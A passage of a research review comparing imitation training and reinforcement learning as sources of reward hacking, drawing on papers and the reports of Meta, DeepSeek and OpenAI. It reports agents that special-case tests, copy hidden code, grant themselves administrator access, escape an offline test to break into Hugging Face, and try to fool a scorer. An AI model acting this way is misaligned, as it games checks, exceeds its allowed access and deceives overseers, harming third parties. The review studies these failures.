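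A small example shows why on-policy data could keep that divergence low. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, using a familiar method in 24% and an unusual one in 1%. If it trains on its own correct attempts until it reproduces them exactly, its KL divergence from the original model is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, the minimum for any policy that always solves the problem. If it instead learns to perfectly imitate demonstrators who use only the unusual method, it also solves the problem every time, but its divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

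Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also has the advantage of keeping the model close to the original, since its examples come from the model itself. But this preserves bad habits along with good ones. If half of the accepted attempts had special-cased a test, the policy closest to the original that always passes would special-case half the time. Honest demonstrations of a method the model rarely uses would move it further from its original behavior and could remove the exploit.

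KL divergence can't fully explain forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement learning model retained more of an earlier task than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence was larger. The two methods were comparable when the model had adapted only a little to the new task. With more training, the SFT model's retention declined with every pass through the data, while the reinforcement learning model's dipped and then recovered.

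Results also depend on which model produced the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from another developer. The Gemma model lost much more of its earlier ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data, than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

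The same paper is about reasoning, but it proves a result that is relevant to exploits. In a simplified setting, reinforcement learning amplifies every strategy that succeeds on the training problems, whereas SFT reinforces only the strategies that were demonstrated. If a faulty test suite lets special-casing succeed, reinforcement learning would amplify it, but SFT on honest demonstrations would not. This formalises the incentive argument for imitation. Real fine-tuning can differ from the simplified setting. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on honest programs made two models cheat more often.

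Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model does. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence of winner-take-all dynamics, in which one successful behaviour crowds out the others. It notes that most comparisons of the two methods used tasks with a single question and answer, so the results may not carry over to agents that act over many turns.

### Giving both methods the same amount of data

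Reinforcement learning usually trains on far more text than the SFT it is compared with, because the policy writes several answers to each prompt. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the difference between the two methods' results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

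For SFT, they collected answers to the same problems from two sources. One was a stronger 14-billion-parameter model, and the other was the model they had just trained by reinforcement learning. With one correct answer per problem, SFT on either source matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Hou and colleagues then changed the number of examples to match different quantities in the reinforcement learning run:

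| Quantity matched | Number of SFT examples | Result on the other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the dataset | about 15,000 | Clearly worse than reinforcement learning |
| Problems solved at least once during reinforcement learning | about 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 examples |
| Correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| All answers, right or wrong | about 138,000 | About as good as reinforcement learning |

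SFT did better than reinforcement learning when trained on a mix of the two sources at the largest size, with 90% of the answers coming from the reinforcement learning model. Part of imitation's supposed weakness therefore came from a shortage of data.

The composition of that data complicates its use as evidence about reward hacking. About 98,000 of the 138,000 examples (71%) had wrong final answers and would have failed any sensible acceptance rule. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained useful intermediate steps. Nine-tenths of the best mixture also came from a model that had already trained on a score. If that model had learned an exploit, training on its answers could have passed the exploit on.

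Some of the differences in test scores may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7%, and the model that copied the 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score higher, so the second model probably wrote its answers in a format that the marking program couldn't read. The trial did not measure exploits.

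### Trials that looked for exploits

The best counts of exploits under both methods come from small experiments, such as Damani and colleagues' number puzzles. Two trials from 2026 add evidence on the effects of combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning or restraining the reinforcement learning itself.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained command-line agents with reinforcement learning after SFT on either a narrow or a diverse set of demonstrations. After narrow SFT, rewards and scores on familiar tasks rose during reinforcement learning, but performance on other tasks fell. The agents' outputs also became shorter, and a reading of their runs suggested that they had learned to stop early. With every other setting unchanged, reinforcement learning after diverse SFT improved performance on the other tasks.

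The researchers attribute the difference to ability. An agent that has learned to do the training tasks has less need of a shortcut. If so, training a model on good demonstrations before training it on a score can reduce reward hacking, even if the demonstrations don't replace the score. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the hacking from scores, lengths and examples of runs. Ordinary overfitting can also improve performance on familiar tasks at the expense of others.

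Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly counted exploits in coding tasks, defining an exploit as a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They were studying why behaviour learned under one system prompt sometimes spreads to others. They hypothesise that a model's default character, the one it shows without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Behaviour learned under a prompt that evokes something close to this default should therefore spread widely.

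Exploits taught under one prompt can spread to others in imitation as well as in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used SFT to teach a model exploits under a prompt for a playful character. The model exploited tests 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. They then repeated the experiment with a model that they had first trained to answer the same way under the playful and default prompts. This time, the exploit was as common under the other prompts as under the playful one. A developer who trains on dubious demonstrations under a special prompt therefore can't assume that the resulting behavior will be limited to that prompt.

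Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the model's behaviour under a reference prompt close to what it was before. Hacking fell from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty did not prevent hacking in Damani and colleagues' puzzles. Because the tasks differed, the two results don't show which feature of the penalty matters, but they show how much a comparison with SFT can depend on the version of reinforcement learning used.

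### Why Meta moved away from demonstrations

*Llama 2* openly reports a change of mind within its team. When the project began, many members preferred demonstrations because the model can learn from every token of an example. Reinforcement learning was known for instability and "seemed a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers.

The team first found that the quality of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Results improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a much smaller set from its own contractors. It stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. It then compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's and found that the model's were often just as good. More demonstrations of that quality would have taught the model little, so the team focused on collecting comparisons instead, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million.

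*Llama 2* gives several reasons why this worked. Contractors vary in how well they write, and a model trained with SFT copies their poor answers along with the good ones. The skill of the best contractors also limits what the model can learn. People agree more about which of two answers is better than about how to write one, and they can judge work that they couldn't have produced. Comparisons were also cheaper and quicker to collect. These reasons concern quality and cost, and none implies that reinforcement learning is less open to exploits.

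Meta's "reinforcement learning" was mostly copying at first. Until the fourth of five rounds, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with a reward model choosing among the largest model's answers. Smaller models trained on the same chosen answers. After the fourth round, the team added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty. Meta's account therefore describes a move from demonstrations written by people to examples selected by a learned score, and exploits can begin to compound at that point.

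The early rounds caused a problem similar to the forgetting in the card game. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at rhyming in poems. The team fixed this by also training on the best answers from all earlier rounds.

The team also guarded against exploits by collecting new comparisons every week on answers from the latest model, because a reward model loses accuracy on outputs unlike those it has seen. It checked its progress against a second reward model, trained on a broader mix of public data, and saw no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging. This check could miss biases they shared, since both learned from human comparisons. GPT-4, used as a more neutral judge, gave the final model a smaller advantage over ChatGPT than Meta's own reward model did, but the final model still won more than 60% of comparisons. The human evaluation covered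 about 4,000 prompts but included none on coding or reasoning, where a model could exploit an automatic check.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, explicitly cited reward hacking as a reason for a design decision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, the first of which, R1-Zero, was trained without SFT. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, R1-Zero's rewards came only from fixed rules that checked whether an answer was correct, for instance by running the code, and whether it had the required format.

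*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the developers, who rejected a learned reward model because they had found that it "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". They also rejected models that score each reasoning step, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a step, and partly because such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires repeated retraining.

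This supports the worry about learned scores, but DeepSeek responded with a better score rather than more demonstrations. It also wanted to rely less on supervised data because gathering it takes so long. A fixed rule doesn't remove the problem either, as the faulty test for `is_prime` shows. Fixed rules suit mathematics problems with known answers better than most tasks.

The second model, R1, alternated between the methods. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists four stages:

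1. SFT on thousands of long worked examples, to make later training more stable.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the developers sampled from the model and kept only if correct, and about 200,000 examples of other kinds.
4. Reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless.

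The fourth stage used learned rewards again because no fixed rule can score helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, as the developers had expected, reward hacking appeared when they used the helpfulness reward model, and links it to worse performance on complex reasoning. The developers don't report a version of the fourth stage that used SFT on demonstrations of helpful answers, which would have been the relevant comparison.

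Once a good model existed, copying it took relatively little compute. Creating the SFT datasets took 5,000 GPU-hours, while training R1-Zero took roughly 101,000 (512 GPUs for about 198 hours). Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to train one model on a score and have others copy it, whatever the effect on exploits.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must retrieve secret data to prove that it got in. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded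 four private code repositories.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

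Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to deceive it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted information about how the scorer worked. METR understands that the scorer made no such check, so a flag obtained by cheating would have passed. In a summary published the next day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

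In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the code into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no control for this. It gave itself administrator access to the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that cheating became more common over the runs that produced the models involved. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common in at least one run.

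The incident shows how much damage reward hacking can do when capable agents have enough time and a way to escape. It doesn't show whether training on demonstrations would have prevented it, because nobody ran the same test on a model trained that way. A model that left Hugging Face alone might have done so because it was more honest or because it lacked the skill to reach it.

Other causes were present. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The agents could also work far longer than OpenAI's products normally allow, and they ran without the instructions those products include. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, adding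 the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the rate more than a hundredfold, with no change in training.

Demonstrations from runs like these would not have helped either. The copied library matched the original exactly, so it would have passed a check of the submitted code alone. SFT would then have trained the next model to copy hidden files.

OpenAI plans to use examples as well as scores to prevent a repeat. It will add more material on safe behaviour by agents to pretraining and filter out synthetic text that might teach misconduct. It also intends to test models that serve as teachers for other models, which suggests some concern that models can pick up bad behaviour by copying. During reinforcement learning, it will add reward models that penalise misconduct. The report gives no measurements of how well these changes work. Reward models that detect cheating could help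 a great deal, but agents may try to fool them, as they did with a scorer that they had only imagined.

The account of how training contributed also depends on OpenAI's own review. METR's investigation covered mainly the week of 7 to 13 July and about 1,300 records of individual agents. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Differences besides the training method

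*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) argues that models must be strictly comparable before researchers attribute a difference between them to the training method. Few trials meet this standard, even when they use the same examples for both methods. In the RLSR experiments, Wang and colleagues used demonstrations either for SFT or as the basis of a similarity reward. They trained the two kinds of model with different software and set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 10 to 30 times higher for SFT. After SFT on one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56.4% to 48.9%, while the models trained with the two versions of the similarity reward scored 53.8% and 57.9%. Some of that difference could come from the larger updates.

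Comparing how often models cheat would require larger tests than most of these trials used. Researchers would need about 2,300 tasks per model, all with an exploit available, to reliably distinguish a 1% cheating rate from a 2% rate. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same method can produce different results.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns frontier models. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI all used reinforcement learning on the main systems in their reports, so none of these reports can show how often an equally capable model trained only on demonstrations would cheat. DeepSeek came closest to this comparison. It trained smaller Qwen and Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to copy R1's 800,000 examples, and separately applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model. But most of the demonstrations came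 from a model that had learned to reason by maximising a score.
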